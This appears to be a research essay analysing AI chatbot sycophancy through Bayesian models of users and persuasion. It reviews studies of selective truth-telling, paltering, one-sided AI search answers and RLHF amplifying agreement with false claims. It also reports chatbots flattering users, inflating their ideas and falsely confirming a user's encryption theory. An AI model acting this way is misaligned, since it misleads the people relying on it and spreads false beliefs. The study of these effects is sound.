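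People don't seem to do this on their own. Leung and Urminsky had some of 130 participants search a second time, and those participants' final beliefs were no less tied to their original ones, although the sample was small. Asking people to imagine the results of the opposite term before they searched roughly halved the gap between the two groups. Changing the answers may be more practical. In an experiment with 793 people, a chatbot instructed to give a balanced answer led to different beliefs than one instructed to give the most relevant answer, and people found both equally useful.

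### Fuller replies and stronger facts

Each simulated reply contains one fact. Real replies usually contain several, which leaves less room for selection. If the chatbot finds three facts and reports only the most pleasing, the threshold is 26%, as in the table. If it must report two of the three, the threshold rises to 60%, and if it must report all three, it can't mislead by selection.

The model also gives every fact the same strength. Suppose instead that half the facts are as weak as the model's and half are strong, with a likelihood ratio of 4. Honest replies then carry much more information, and the threshold rises from 42% to 92% when the chatbot has two facts to choose from. With ten facts, the threshold is only 31%, because the chatbot can usually find a strong fact that supports the false claim.

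Finally, every fact in the model plainly favours one side, whereas a real chatbot can slant an ambiguous one. It might describe a study that found no link between vaccines and autism as a sign that scientists are still worried enough to look. A failed decryption would be much harder to present as good news without lying. If a chatbot with two unfavourable facts can present one as support half the time, the threshold falls from 42% to 24%.

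### How people respond to selected truths

The naive user never considers what the chatbot has left out, and many people don't either. In Enke's *What You See Is All There Is* (2020), a computer drew six numbers between 50 and 150, and participants earned money for estimating the average. Each participant saw one number and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. The computer then showed mostly numbers on the same side of 100 as the guess, following a rule the participant knew.

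In one task the numbers were 150, 110, 150, 110, 90 and 50. A participant who guessed "above" saw only the first four, which average 130. Since she knew that the two hidden numbers had to be below 100, her best estimate of the overall average was 110. The median answer was 120, compared with 110 in a control group that saw stand-ins for the hidden numbers. Intermediate medians such as 120 partly reflect a mixture of people, because the most common patterns were to correct fully for the hidden numbers and to ignore them completely. An on-screen reminder reduced the neglect by about half. The naive-user model therefore fits some people well and others poorly.

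A true statement can also suggest more than it supports. In 2021 the Chicago Tribune ran the headline "A Healthy Doctor Died Two Weeks After Getting a COVID Vaccine". *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation* notes that there was no evidence at the time that the vaccine had killed him. The simulated user would give such a headline only the weight it deserved, so in this respect the model understates how much selected truths can mislead.

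Walsh's *Study shows impact of misleading headlines from mainstream news* describes research that combined experiments on 130 vaccine stories with data on what people saw on Facebook. The researchers estimated that stories that raised doubts about vaccines but had not been flagged by fact-checkers reduced people's intention to get vaccinated 46 times as much as flagged misinformation did. This was mainly because flagged stories received only 0.3% of the views. A false story persuaded the people who saw it more than an unflagged story did, which agrees with the model's ranking of invention above selection.

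The closest experiment to a factual chatbot is in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026). Participants named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and discussed it with GPT-4o, which had instructions to argue for it. Their belief rose by 11.9 points on a 100-point scale. When GPT-4o also had instructions to use only accurate arguments, belief rose by 4.6 points.

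Part of this reduction came from the roughly 15% of conversations in which GPT-4o did not argue for the theory. In many of these, it began by presenting accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory. When it did argue for the theory, it still had 64% of its usual effect. An automatic fact-check rated about 6% of its claims false.

Costello and colleagues provide good evidence that a chatbot can strengthen a false belief with mostly true statements, and that requiring accuracy weakens the effect considerably. However, their chatbot argued for a fixed conclusion, so the experiment did not test the feedback that arises when a sycophantic chatbot takes its conclusion from the user.

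### Whether chatbots that cite sources fit the model

Chandra and colleagues compare the factual sycophant to a chatbot that uses retrieval-augmented generation, which looks up documents and bases its answers on them. Batista and Griffiths contrast search engines, which select from existing content, with chatbots, which generate new content. Retrieval should make a chatbot more like a search engine, and so more like the factual sycophant, if the chatbot faithfully reports what it finds.

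*DeepTRACE* (Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) audited AI search tools in August 2025, including "deep research" tools that search at length and write a report. The audit used 168 questions about contested issues, such as "Why can alternative energy effectively not replace fossil fuels?" Between 55% and 95% of the deep research answers were one-sided, meaning they did not include statements on both sides.

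GPT-5's deep research tool came closest to the factual sycophant. Only 12.5% of its relevant statements lacked support in the sources it listed, but 55% of its answers were one-sided. It also gave one-sided answers to opposite versions of the same question. Its answers averaged 142 statements, so even a long answer can be one-sided. Perplexity's tool is a poor match for a chatbot that reports only what it has found, because 97.5% of its relevant statements lacked support in the sources it listed. These figures predate current models, and even an impartial source may give a one-sided answer when asked why something can't work.

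*Synthetic Sources?* (2026) cites earlier work showing that AI search engines consistently answer some questions without searching, using what the model learned in training. In those cases the chatbot has not retrieved any facts to select from.

Training may also encourage chatbots to tell the truth selectively. In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied paltering, the use of literally true statements to mislead, as when a seller mentions a fund's strong past returns but not its risks. In two small language models, training for user satisfaction made paltering more frequent and more harmful. It also greatly increased false claims. A rule against false statements would address only the false claims, not the paltering.

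Such a rule would also fail to prevent much of the flattery in real spirals. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) found that 37.5% of the chatbots' messages in the conversations it analysed ascribed grand significance to the user. One message told a user that an idea was the kind that becomes worth billions. A fact-checker could verify little in a remark like that, and the model can't represent it, since every reply in the model is a report about the world.

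## A user who knows the chatbot may flatter, and Bayesian persuasion

The simulated users so far have believed that every reply is impartial. Chandra and colleagues also simulated users who know that the chatbot may be sycophantic, as real users might after a warning, and some of them still became certain of a falsehood. The researchers compare this result to Bayesian persuasion, the theory of how a sender can influence a rational receiver by committing to a known rule for revealing information. In this theory, knowing the rule does not fully protect the receiver, but there is a strict limit on how often the sender can mislead her.

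### The prosecutor and the judge

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) describes a judge who must convict or acquit each defendant. She and the prosecutor both know that 30% of defendants are guilty, and she convicts if she thinks guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor wants every defendant convicted. He chooses the investigation, for instance which forensic tests to run and which witnesses to call, but he must report the outcome honestly. The judge knows which investigation he chose and why.

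The judge acquits everyone if there is no investigation, and convicts 30% of defendants if the investigation always reveals the truth. The prosecutor does best with an investigation that, out of 100 defendants, incriminates all 30 who are guilty and 30 of the 70 who are innocent. Half of those incriminated are guilty, which is just enough for the judge to convict. She therefore convicts 60 of the 100 defendants, although she knows that only 30 are guilty.

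The judge makes no error in reasoning, and after listening to the prosecutor she decides 70 cases correctly, the same number as if she had acquitted everyone. A more informative investigation would have let her decide more cases correctly, but the prosecutor chose not to run one.

### How often a sender can mislead a well-informed receiver

The judge's belief in guilt is 50% in 60 cases and zero in the other 40, which averages to 30%, her prior. The average must equal the prior for any investigation. Multiplying the probability of guilt after each result by how often that result occurs gives the share of defendants who are guilty and receive that result. These shares add up to the total share who are guilty, which is the prior. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that Bayes' rule places no other restriction on the sender. For any spread of posteriors that averages to the prior, some investigation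 produces it.

The restriction holds only if the receiver knows how the evidence arises. A judge who wrongly thought the investigation never incriminates innocent people would be certain of guilt in 60 of 100 cases, and her average belief in guilt would be 60% instead of 30%. She would be in the same position as the naive chatbot user.

A similar argument limits how often a receiver with a correct model can become highly confident in something false. Suppose 19,800 users each ask a chatbot about a different claim. Half the claims are true, and every user starts at even odds. We stop each conversation as soon as the user is 99% sure that her claim is true. Because the users have a correct model of the chatbot, at least 99% of those who reach this threshold are right. Only 9,900 claims are true, so at most 9,900 of these users can be right. At most 100 can therefore be wrong, which is one in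 99 of the 9,900 users with false claims.

In general, if a claim is false, the chance that such a user ever reaches a given level of confidence in it is at most

prior odds of the claim ÷ odds at that level of confidence

This limit applies to conversations of any length and to any sender strategy, including lying, provided the user's model of that strategy is correct. In the judge's case, the prior odds of guilt are 3 to 7 and the judge convicts at odds of 1 to 1, so the limit is 3/7. The prosecutor reaches this limit exactly, since the judge convicts 3/7 of innocent defendants. The table gives the limit for other cases.

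| Confidence in the falsehood | Limit with a 10% prior | Limit with a 30% prior | Limit with a 50% prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 11% | 43% | no limit |
| 60% | 7% | 29% | 67% |
| 75% | 4% | 14% | 33% |
| 90% | 1.2% | 5% | 11% |
| 99% | 0.1% | 0.4% | 1% |

The protection is strong at 99% confidence, the level that Chandra and colleagues call catastrophic, and weak at levels close to the prior. A user might start at even odds that vaccines are dangerous and cancel her vaccination appointment once she is 60% sure. A sender could bring up to two thirds of users like her to that point, even if they all knew the sender's rule.

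### The informed user in the simulation

Chandra and colleagues build their informed user in four levels. The level-0 chatbot is impartial. The level-1 user is naive and assumes every reply comes from the impartial chatbot. The level-2 chatbot is sycophantic and picks its replies to please the naive user. The level-3 user is the informed one, who knows how the level-2 chatbot works but not how often it flatters. She starts by treating every value of the sycophancy rate π from 0 to 1 as equally likely, and after each reply she updates her beliefs about both the vaccines and π.

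If she knew π exactly, she would give less weight to agreement but not to contradiction. A chatbot that can invent evidence never contradicts her while flattering her, so any contradiction must come from an impartial reply and keeps its full likelihood ratio of 1.5. The ratio for agreement falls to 1.14 at π = 0.5 and 1.05 at π = 0.8. To go from even odds to 99% on agreement alone, she would need 12 agreeing replies from an impartial chatbot, 35 at π = 0.5, and 104 at π = 0.8, which is more than the 100 rounds in the simulated conversation.

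Informed users in the simulation learned, on average, how sycophantic their chatbot was. They discounted its replies and stayed near even odds when π was high, and became increasingly confident of the truth when π was low. Catastrophic spirals were much rarer than among naive users at every value of π, but from π = 0.1 to 0.5 they were still significantly more frequent than with an impartial chatbot. They became rarer again from π = 0.6, because heavy flattery is easy to detect.

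The informed user's model is correct except that she doesn't know π, so the limit applies to the rate of catastrophic spirals averaged over her prior. She considers all values of π from 0 to 1 equally likely, and the average rate over that range can't exceed about 1%. The rate can be higher for some values of π if it is lower for others. The range from 0.1 to 0.5 has 40% of her prior, so the average rate within it is at most about 2.5%. For naive users, the rate reaches 50%.

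Even a fully honest chatbot comes close to the 1% limit. As worked out earlier, 0.8% of users who rightly trust an impartial chatbot still reach 99% confidence in the falsehood at some point, because the evidence happens to mislead them. Chandra and colleagues are therefore right that sycophancy raises the rate for informed users, but most of the danger in their first simulation came from the user not knowing about it. Their conclusion that we should not think of spirals as the result of insufficient vigilance is hard to accept, because in their model a user who is vigilant in the right way avoids nearly all of them.

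They reply that small rates matter at scale, and quote Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI: "0.1% of a billion users is still a million people". The arithmetic is correct, but the simulated rates apply to users who start at even odds. If a billion informed users each gave an outlandish theory one chance in a million, the limit would let only about ten of them become 99% sure of it. Small rates among rational, informed users could therefore add up to many people misled about questions they had considered open, but would not explain many cases like that of Allan Brooks unless those people found the theory fairly plausible from the start.

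### Why the truthful chatbot does worse here

Chandra and colleagues also paired the informed user with the factual sycophant, which says only true things but chooses which ones to say. Spirals became more frequent as π rose, and the increase was significant from π = 0.2. Informed users spiraled more often with the factual sycophant than with the chatbots that make things up, while naive users spiraled less often with it.

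Chandra and colleagues' explanation is that selecting among true facts is harder to detect than inventing evidence, and the agreement rates support this. Suppose vaccines are safe and the user keeps saying they are dangerous. A chatbot that always flatters and can invent evidence agrees with her every time. A flattering chatbot that must choose between two true headlines agrees in 64% of rounds, only slightly more than the 60% she would expect from an honest chatbot if vaccines were dangerous.

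Some of the additional false certainty may also be a less worrying side effect of additional learning. A user can become certain of something, true or false, only if she finds the replies worth believing, and true replies remain worth believing even when a flatterer selects them. Suppose she knows that the chatbot always picks the more pleasing of two true headlines. If the reply is unwelcome, both headlines must have been unwelcome, so she should give it a likelihood ratio of 2.25 instead of 1.5. A welcome reply still has a ratio of 1.31. On average, she learns the truth between a fifth and almost a half faster than she would from an impartial chatbot, depending on which opinion she voices. A count of catastrophic spirals alone can't separate the additional false certainty from the additional learning.

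A similar problem affects a result of Konigsberg, who let each simulated user talk to a second person after the chatbot. Informed users almost never became deluded, yet they passed on between 85% and 95% as much "contagion" as naive users. Konigsberg measures contagion by how far the listener's belief ends up from where it would have been if the user had talked to an impartial chatbot. So an informed user who learned nothing from a flatterer, and has nothing useful to pass on, counts as contagious. At π = 1, about half of naive users are certain of the truth and half of the falsehood, so on average they don't help their listeners either. The result shows that vigilance can't replace the information an impartial chatbot would have supplied, but it doesn't show that vigilant users spread delusions.

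### What the user has to suspect

The informed user is very hard to fool by agreement alone. Suppose she voices the same theory in every round and the chatbot agrees every time. After n rounds, her odds have been multiplied by

1.5 × (1 − 0.6ⁿ⁺¹) ÷ (1 − 0.4ⁿ⁺¹)

which rises towards 1.5 but never reaches it. To her, endless agreement is worth no more than a single impartial report, because each further reply mostly raises her estimate of π. If she starts at even odds, she never gets past 60%. If she starts at one in a million and receives 50 reassurances, she ends at about 1.5 in a million. A naive user who counted the same 50 reassurances as independent evidence would end at 99.8%.

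She doesn't need to be very suspicious at the start. The next table is for a user who assumes the chatbot either is impartial or agrees with everything. She starts at even odds on a false theory and voices it every round, and the chatbot always agrees.

| Initial probability that the chatbot agrees with everything | Highest belief in the false theory | Belief after 50 replies |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | approaches 100% | over 99.9% |
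| 1 in a million | 99.6%, after 15 replies | 50% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 92%, after 7 replies | 50% |
| 1 in 20 | 70%, after 4 replies | 50% |

Even if a user suspects flattery with a probability of only one in a million, her confidence eventually falls back, though it first passes 99%. If she suspects it with a probability of one in a thousand, her confidence never passes 99%. The naive user stays certain only because she gives flattery a probability of exactly zero.

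But a user who suspects flattery can still become certain if she rules out the rate at which it actually occurs. Suppose she is sure that the chatbot flatters in at most half its replies, and considers every rate up to that equally likely. If it agrees with her every time, her confidence passes 99% after 31 replies.

A user who only ever voices her own theory can also fail to learn the sycophancy rate, because all she observes is how often the chatbot agrees with her. With the simulation's settings, an impartial chatbot agrees with a true theory 60% of the time, and a chatbot that flatters in a third of its replies agrees with a false theory just as often. She can't tell these two cases apart, however many replies she gets. If the actual sycophancy rate is above one third, and she starts at even odds with no view about that rate, her belief in the false theory settles at 60%, and she never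 finds out that it is wrong.

She can escape by sometimes arguing the other side. An impartial chatbot that agrees with the theory 60% of the time will agree with its denial 40% of the time, whereas a flatterer will agree with both more often than an impartial chatbot would. In the simulation, users voice each opinion in proportion to their belief in it, so they run this test automatically at first, but less often as they become more confident.

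### Whether a sycophant is a persuader

Chandra and colleagues call their result "analogous" to Bayesian persuasion, and Konigsberg describes their framework as an application of it. In both, a rational receiver can know the sender's rule and still end up wrong. But the prosecutor designs the investigation to produce as many convictions as possible, while the sycophantic chatbot has no target belief.

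This difference affects how much harm to expect. The prosecutor reaches the limit because he incriminates exactly as many innocent people as the judge will tolerate. An informed user soon stops listening to a sycophant that agrees with everything. To mislead as many informed users as the limit allows, a chatbot would have to contradict them often enough to remain believable, but a rule that only pleases the user in the current round gives it no reason to.

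The theory's other assumption, that the sender commits to a rule, fits chatbots fairly well, because training largely fixes how a model responds before a conversation begins. But the user can't read the rule, whereas the judge knows which investigation the prosecutor chose. The theory is still useful if the sender can't commit, because Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that such a sender never gains more from communication than one who can.

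Other models are closer to the chatbot's situation. In *Persuasion via Weak Institutions*, a firm reads a central bank's report before deciding how much to invest. With some probability the report follows an official rule, and otherwise a political leader chooses the message. The firm can't tell which has happened, just as the user can't tell a flattering reply from an impartial one. But the leader has a fixed aim, while a sycophantic chatbot's aim changes with what the user says. *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* (Cheng and Reshidi, 2026) gives the sender a fixed aim by making the sender the AI company, which wants its model to look as reliable as advertised.

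Bayesian persuasion has also been used to study how language models persuade. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (Cheng and You, 2025) used debates that people had held online and elsewhere. One model, the sender, argued for a position, and a small Llama model, the receiver, reported its stance before and after. Stronger senders such as DeepSeek-R1 shifted the receiver's stance further. Reinforcement learning that rewarded successful persuasion made a sender with three billion parameters about as persuasive as much larger models. It also made that sender more persuasive with receivers it had not trained against.

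These results show that training can make a model better at persuading other models when it has a position to defend. They are weaker evidence about informed people. Cheng and You asked 45 participants to check 149 of the exchanges, and the participants generally found the receiver's changes of stance reasonable. But the receiver saw only the sender's messages, not a description of the rule behind them, so its beliefs were not guaranteed to average to its prior. The sender also argued for a fixed position, whereas a sycophant would take its position from the receiver.

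### Subtracting the expected slant

In Conlon and Schwardmann's model, users correct the AI's advice for the slant they expect, so expected flattery does no harm. The AI starts from its own estimate, which is informative but imperfect, and shifts it towards each user's leaning. The user subtracts the usual shift, then takes a weighted average of the result and her initial view.

Suppose one user is inclined to invest 60% of her savings and another 40%, and both give the AI's advice the same weight as their own view. The AI's estimate is 52%, but it slants its advice 6 points toward each user's inclination, as both expect. It recommends 58% to the first user and 46% to the second. Each corrects for the slant and recovers 52%. They end up at 56% and 46%, so the gap has narrowed from 20 points to 10. It would have narrowed by the same amount if the AI had not slanted its advice and both users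 had known that.

Now suppose the AI slants its advice by 12 points while the users still subtract 6. They end up at 59% and 43%, a gap of 16 points. The advice still brings them closer together, but less so. In general,

change in the gap = weight on the advice × [2 × (actual slant − expected slant) − initial gap]

With a slant of 18 points, the unexpected part is more than half the initial gap, and the two users end up 22 points apart.

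Even when users expect sycophancy, the advice is less useful to them if the size of the slant is unpredictable. The weight a user gives the advice is the variance of the user's own view divided by the sum of that variance, the variance of the AI's error and the variance of the slant. If these are 100, 60 and 40, the weight is one half, as in the example. If the slant never varied, the weight would be 62.5%, and the same advice would narrow the gap to 7.5 points. In this model, a chatbot that always flatters by the same large amount is better for informed users than one that flatters by smaller but erratic amounts.

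Users recover all the information here, while the informed user of Chandra and colleagues recovers very little from a heavy flatterer, because the two models represent flattery differently. Conlon and Schwardmann add flattery to the AI's estimate, so the user can subtract it and recover the estimate. In Chandra and colleagues' model, a flattering reply replaces the evidence, so when every reply is flattering the user has nothing to recover. Financial advice that overstates the case for investing resembles the first kind of flattery. ChatGPT falsely told Brooks that attacks on encryption had succeeded, so he could not have learned what the tests had shown by discounting its reply for flattery.

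In the first model, a user could also remove the slant by asking once while leaning each way and averaging the two answers. She would receive 58% and 46%, which average to the AI's own estimate of 52%. She wouldn't need to know how sycophantic the AI was.

In their experiment, Conlon and Schwardmann found that advice narrowed the gap between people's choices more among those who used AI tools at least weekly than among others. They interpret this as a sign that frequent users have learned how much slant to expect. The result fits the model, but a simpler explanation is that frequent users give the advice more weight, which also narrows the gap as long as the unexpected slant is small. Frequent users also chose to use AI tools often, so they may differ from others in other ways.

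### Judging a source by whether it agrees

A user who can't check a chatbot's answers may judge its reliability by whether they match what she already believes, which is sometimes rational. Cheng and Reshidi describe a 2006 model by Gentzkow and Shapiro in which a source gains a reputation for quality by reporting what its audience expects. This happens because the expected answer is more often the true one, and a well-informed source gives the true answer more often than a poorly informed one.

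In that model, then, agreement raises the user's trust, but it makes the informed user of Chandra and colleagues more suspicious, because the two users compare an honest chatbot with different alternatives. Suppose a user is 80% sure of a claim and the chatbot agrees. An honest chatbot that is right 60% of the time would agree with probability 56%, one that answers at random with probability 50%, and one that always flatters with certainty. Agreement is therefore slight evidence that the chatbot is honest rather than random, but stronger evidence that it is a flatterer rather than honest.

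A warning can therefore work or backfire depending on its wording. A notice that a chatbot can make mistakes suggests that the alternative to an honest source is a random one. If a user considers only that alternative and is certain of her own view, she will trust the chatbot more each time it agrees with her. After 20 agreements in a row, her odds that it is honest will have risen 38-fold. A notice that the chatbot tends to agree with people, whether or not they are right, suggests the alternative she needs to consider, which is a source that flatters her.

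Rational people who judge a source's reliability by whether it agrees with them can also come to disagree about something on which they had agreed, even after hearing the same statements. Suppose a source is either right 90% of the time or wrong 90% of the time, and Ann and Ben initially consider both equally likely. The source asserts a claim that Ann thinks is 90% likely to be true and Ben thinks is 10% likely. Ann is now 82% confident that the source is usually right, and Ben is 82% confident that it is usually wrong. The source then asserts an unrelated claim that both had considered 50% likely. Ann's confidence in that claim rises to 76%, while Ben's falls to 24%.

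Chandra and colleagues place their work in a tradition that studies such effects, citing Jern and colleagues, who argued in 2014 that polarisation is not always irrational, and Henderson and Gebharter, who examined the role of source reliability in 2021. A sycophantic source adds to the problem because it tells Ann and Ben different things. Each hears it endorse their own view of the first claim, so both come to trust it if they don't suspect flattery. They would then agree that it is reliable while relying on replies that contradict each other.

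Cheng and Reshidi summarise work by Gentzkow and colleagues (2025) on people who judge a source by whether it agrees with their own reasoning. If that reasoning is even slightly biased, they come to trust like-minded sources too much. The sources in that work mostly don't act strategically, so the excess trust doesn't depend on anyone trying to win it.

### Users who notice flattery

People find ways to detect sycophancy. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) analysed 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from the second half of 2025 on a Reddit forum about ChatGPT. Some users recognised stock phrases of praise. Others submitted ideas they knew were bad, compared the answers with those of other chatbots, or noticed that the answer changed when they reworded the question. Some pretended to be a different person.

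Submitting an idea known to be bad shows how the chatbot responds when the user already has the right answer, and posing as someone else shows whether the response depends on who is asking. A user who only presents her own theory learns neither of these things. Stock praise is a less reliable sign of flattery, because a chatbot could drop the compliments and still select its arguments to suit the user. A user who had learned to look for compliments would then trust it more.

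An experiment by Sun and Wang suggests that people discount a chatbot's sycophancy more when its manner makes the sycophancy obvious. According to Noshin and colleagues, participants trusted a sycophantic chatbot less when it was also very friendly, because its agreement then seemed insincere. Conlon and Schwardmann report from the same line of work that agreement without flattery increased trust but hardly changed attitudes to the topic, self-driving cars.

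Noticing sycophancy doesn't always lead people to discount it. Chandra and colleagues cite four studies in which some participants became more sceptical once they noticed it, while others accepted it as valid or even desirable. Noshin and colleagues found that many users were irritated or alarmed, but some who were dealing with trauma, mental health problems or isolation sought out affirming replies for emotional support. These findings don't show how common each reaction is, since people who post about sycophancy on a forum are not typical users.

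A user can also enjoy flattery and give it no weight as evidence, and most of the posts don't show whether the writer's beliefs changed. The models treat a reply purely as evidence, so they can't represent a user who wants comfort and knows that she is getting it.

Brooks and Eugene Torres are harder to reconcile with the model of an informed user, because both kept spiralling after they came to suspect that ChatGPT was being sycophantic. Chandra and colleagues mention this as a reason to ask whether even an ideal reasoner might fail to discount flattery, but their ideal reasoner discounts it so heavily that unbroken agreement would barely have moved her. She also re-evaluates everything she has heard whenever her estimate of π changes, so if Brooks had shared her assumptions, his suspicion should have undone most of the effect of the earlier reassurances. People may not go back over old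 evidence like this. Brooks also asked ChatGPT for reality checks, but its answers could have helped him only if he had considered what it would have said if the theory were worthless.

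## Why the chatbot agrees: models of training and of the company

The simulations so far keep the sycophancy rate π constant. Their conclusions may not hold if π depends on the topic, what the user has said, or how the company trained its model.

Researchers use "update" in different senses when explaining why chatbots agree with users. During a conversation, the program stays the same and only the text it responds to changes. In training, developers alter the program so that it produces more of the replies that score well. A company can also decide, before training, how its next model should use the information it has when answering. A user who tells a chatbot that it is wrong may change its next reply, but this does not retrain it or change the company's policy.

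### Moving towards the user within a conversation

A chatbot can be justified in moving somewhat towards the user's view, because her opinion can be evidence. Suppose a chatbot gives a negotiation a 50% chance of ending in a deal, and the user, who has met the other side, says she expects one. If users in her position are right 60% of the time, both when there is a deal and when there isn't, the chatbot should raise its estimate to 60% by Bayes' rule.

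*BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) tried to separate this legitimate movement from flattery. Language models were asked for probabilities about how an unfinished conversation would end, whether an action was moral, and whether people in a given country would accept it. One version of each question gave only the evidence. Another added that a named third person believed in a particular outcome, and another replaced that person with "I". If that person's opinion is as informative as the user's, any extra movement in the model's probability when the user holds the view is sycophancy.

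GPT-4o mini moved by 0.40 in log-odds when the user stated a view, which equals the effect of one honest reply in the vaccine simulation. But it moved by 0.32 when a third person held the same view, so only 0.08 was due to the view being the user's. Claude Haiku 4.5 moved by 0.15, and about half of that was due to the user. In the smallest Llama model, the user accounted for essentially the whole shift of 1.16, though the total fell to 0.51 when the researchers asked each question five times. These models are small, some are old, and the figures depend on how the questions are asked.

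The comparison with a third person could understate or overstate flattery. Atwell and colleagues expect that mentioning only one outside opinion hints at the user's own leaning, so the third-person version may already contain some flattery. But a user often knows more about her own situation than a stranger does, which would justify a larger shift when the opinion is hers.

They also checked whether each answer followed from the model's own stated prior and likelihoods. GPT-4o mini typically missed the Bayesian answer by about 20 percentage points before anyone expressed an opinion, and the user's opinion changed this error by only about one point overall. The opinion added about 10 points to the error where the model's estimate had been too high and removed about 10 where it had been too low. This is largely arithmetic, since raising an estimate that is already too high must increase its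 error. The Bayesian answer also leaves out the user's opinion, so even a legitimate shift in response to that opinion counts as a departure from Bayes' rule.

In a long conversation, the user may have formed her opinion from the chatbot's earlier replies. Her opinion then gives the chatbot no new evidence, so the chatbot should not change its estimate. If GPT-4o mini moved its estimate by 0.40 in log-odds every time a user repeated the same view, it would go from even odds to more than 99% after twelve repetitions. It would be making the same mistake as a user who counts repeated reassurances as independent evidence, and the two could make each other certain even if no one had rewarded flattery. Atwell and colleagues tested single statements, so their results don't show whether chatbots do this.

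The agreement rate also depends on the chatbot's input. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, gave 14 models 3,298 messages designed to provoke agreement and counted the replies that failed to challenge a claim when they should have. Adding a paragraph that described the user raised the share of such replies by 7 percentage points on average. The increase was 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 for GPT-4o mini. Without such a description, the models agreed inappropriately with 34% of messages in which the user seemed closed to disagreement and 14% of those in which the user seemed open to it. These rates are a poor guide to ordinary conversations because the users were invented and the messages were provocative, but the differences are large enough to matter for the simulation.

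Suppose π is 14% while the user is undecided and rises to 34% as she becomes certain and stops inviting disagreement. At even odds, 59% of replies favour the truth, and she tends to drift towards it. Once she is nearly certain of the falsehood, only 40% do, so the falsehood is an attractor. A researcher who measured π only in the first few messages would put it below the threshold of one in six and wrongly conclude that every user eventually returns to the truth.

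### What training on ratings does to agreement

The most common explanation for sycophancy is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of replies, and a separate reward model learns from their choices to score replies. Developers then train the chatbot to produce high-scoring replies without departing too far from how it behaved before this step.

In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) work out when this process makes a chatbot agree more often with false claims. They assume unlimited comparison data and perfect optimisation. Under these assumptions, training multiplies the probability of each reply by e^(βr), where r is the reply's score and β is the strength of the training pressure, then rescales the results to add up to 1. Agreement becomes more frequent exactly when the average of e^(βr) is higher among agreeing replies than among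 correcting ones.

The simplest case is one in which all agreeing replies have the same score and all correcting replies have the same score. If raters prefer agreement to correction with probability p, the standard scoring formula makes the gap between the two scores log(p/(1 − p)). Training then has a simple effect:

odds of agreement after training = odds before × (p ÷ (1 − p))^β

This has the same form as Bayes' rule, with the raters' preference as the likelihood ratio and β as the number of times that ratio is applied. The table shows the results for a chatbot that initially agrees with 10% of false claims.

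| Raters who prefer the agreeing reply | Agreement after training, β = 1 | β = 5 | β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 8% | 4% | 1% |
| 50% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 52.5% | 11% | 15% | 23% |
| 59% | 14% | 41% | 81% |

The last two rows correspond to real data. Bhattacharjee and colleagues graded how agreeable the replies were in three collections of human choices. When one reply was more agreeable than the other, raters chose it about 59% of the time in Chatbot Arena and HH-RLHF, and about 52.5% in Community Alignment. Even a weak preference can therefore have a large effect if training pressure is strong.

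But these percentages cover both true and false claims, and raters should prefer agreement with a true claim. On false claims about morals or relationships, the more agreeable reply's win rate exceeded its loss rate by 23 percentage points in Chatbot Arena and by 3 in HH-RLHF. In Community Alignment, it lost slightly more often than it won. Whether training on these ratings increases or reduces agreement with false claims therefore depends on whose ratings developers use.

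Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the preference for agreement is strongest when the person who wrote the question also rates the answers, because that person may hold the misconception behind the question. Chatbot Arena's large figure fits this conjecture, since its users rate answers to their own questions. But the three collections also differ in their raters, instructions and subject matter.

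Training can reduce agreement even when raters prefer most agreeing replies to a correction. Suppose raters prefer each of nine out of ten agreeing replies to a correction 55% of the time, but reject the tenth, which is absurd, 99% of the time. The average score of agreeing replies is then lower than that of corrections, and light training reduces agreement by making the absurd replies rarer. But once the training strength β exceeds about 0.47, the increase in the nine mildly preferred replies outweighs the loss of the absurd one, and agreement rises above its initial level. So a developer who measures sycophancy after a little training could wrongly conclude that full training will reduce it.

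Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models favour agreement, using factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer. They generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each question and scored them with public reward models. Agreement had the higher average score on 30% to 40% of the questions. Choosing the highest-scoring of several replies made agreement more frequent on those questions and less frequent on the others, as the theory predicts. A fully trained model was more sycophantic overall than the version before this stage of training.

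Their remedy is to subtract a penalty from the score of any reply that agrees with a false claim. In the simple case the penalty equals the score gap, which is 0.36 when 59% of raters prefer agreement. They prove that this prevents the increase with the smallest possible change to the trained model. Applying the penalty requires a program that reliably recognises agreement with a false claim during training. This is hardest on the contested questions where sycophancy is most likely to go unnoticed.

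Sycophancy can also enter through the instructions for an automated grader. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a language model write grading rules for values such as supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. One set of rules rewarded replies that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". They trained a small Llama model under rules that promoted each of 20 values and, separately, under rules that promoted its opposite. After 1,000 training steps, the rate of inappropriate agreement averaged 39.9% when the rules promoted the values and 36.9% when they promoted the opposites. The gap grew steadily during training, but the researchers had picked values likely to produce it. Values chosen at random raised agreement in some cases and lowered it in others.

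Changing the reward can reduce sycophancy too. Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, had a model answer each true/false question many times and predict its other answers. They rewarded accurate predictions and answers that were more common than predicted, without telling the model which answers were correct. The share of answers that flipped under pressure from the user fell from 23% to 4%. This shows that the reward influences sycophancy, but not that an earlier reward caused the original 23% rate.

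The clearest evidence from a deployed chatbot concerns an update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025. According to Cheng and Reshidi, OpenAI attributed the update's sycophancy partly to giving too much weight to short-term user feedback, such as thumbs-up ratings. Other papers cite a model by Gallacher (2026) in which sycophancy rises with user satisfaction. This creates a feedback loop only if users are more satisfied the more the chatbot agrees, but Conlon and Schwardmann found no sign that people want more sycophancy than current chatbots offer.

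### A learner that confuses agreement with approval

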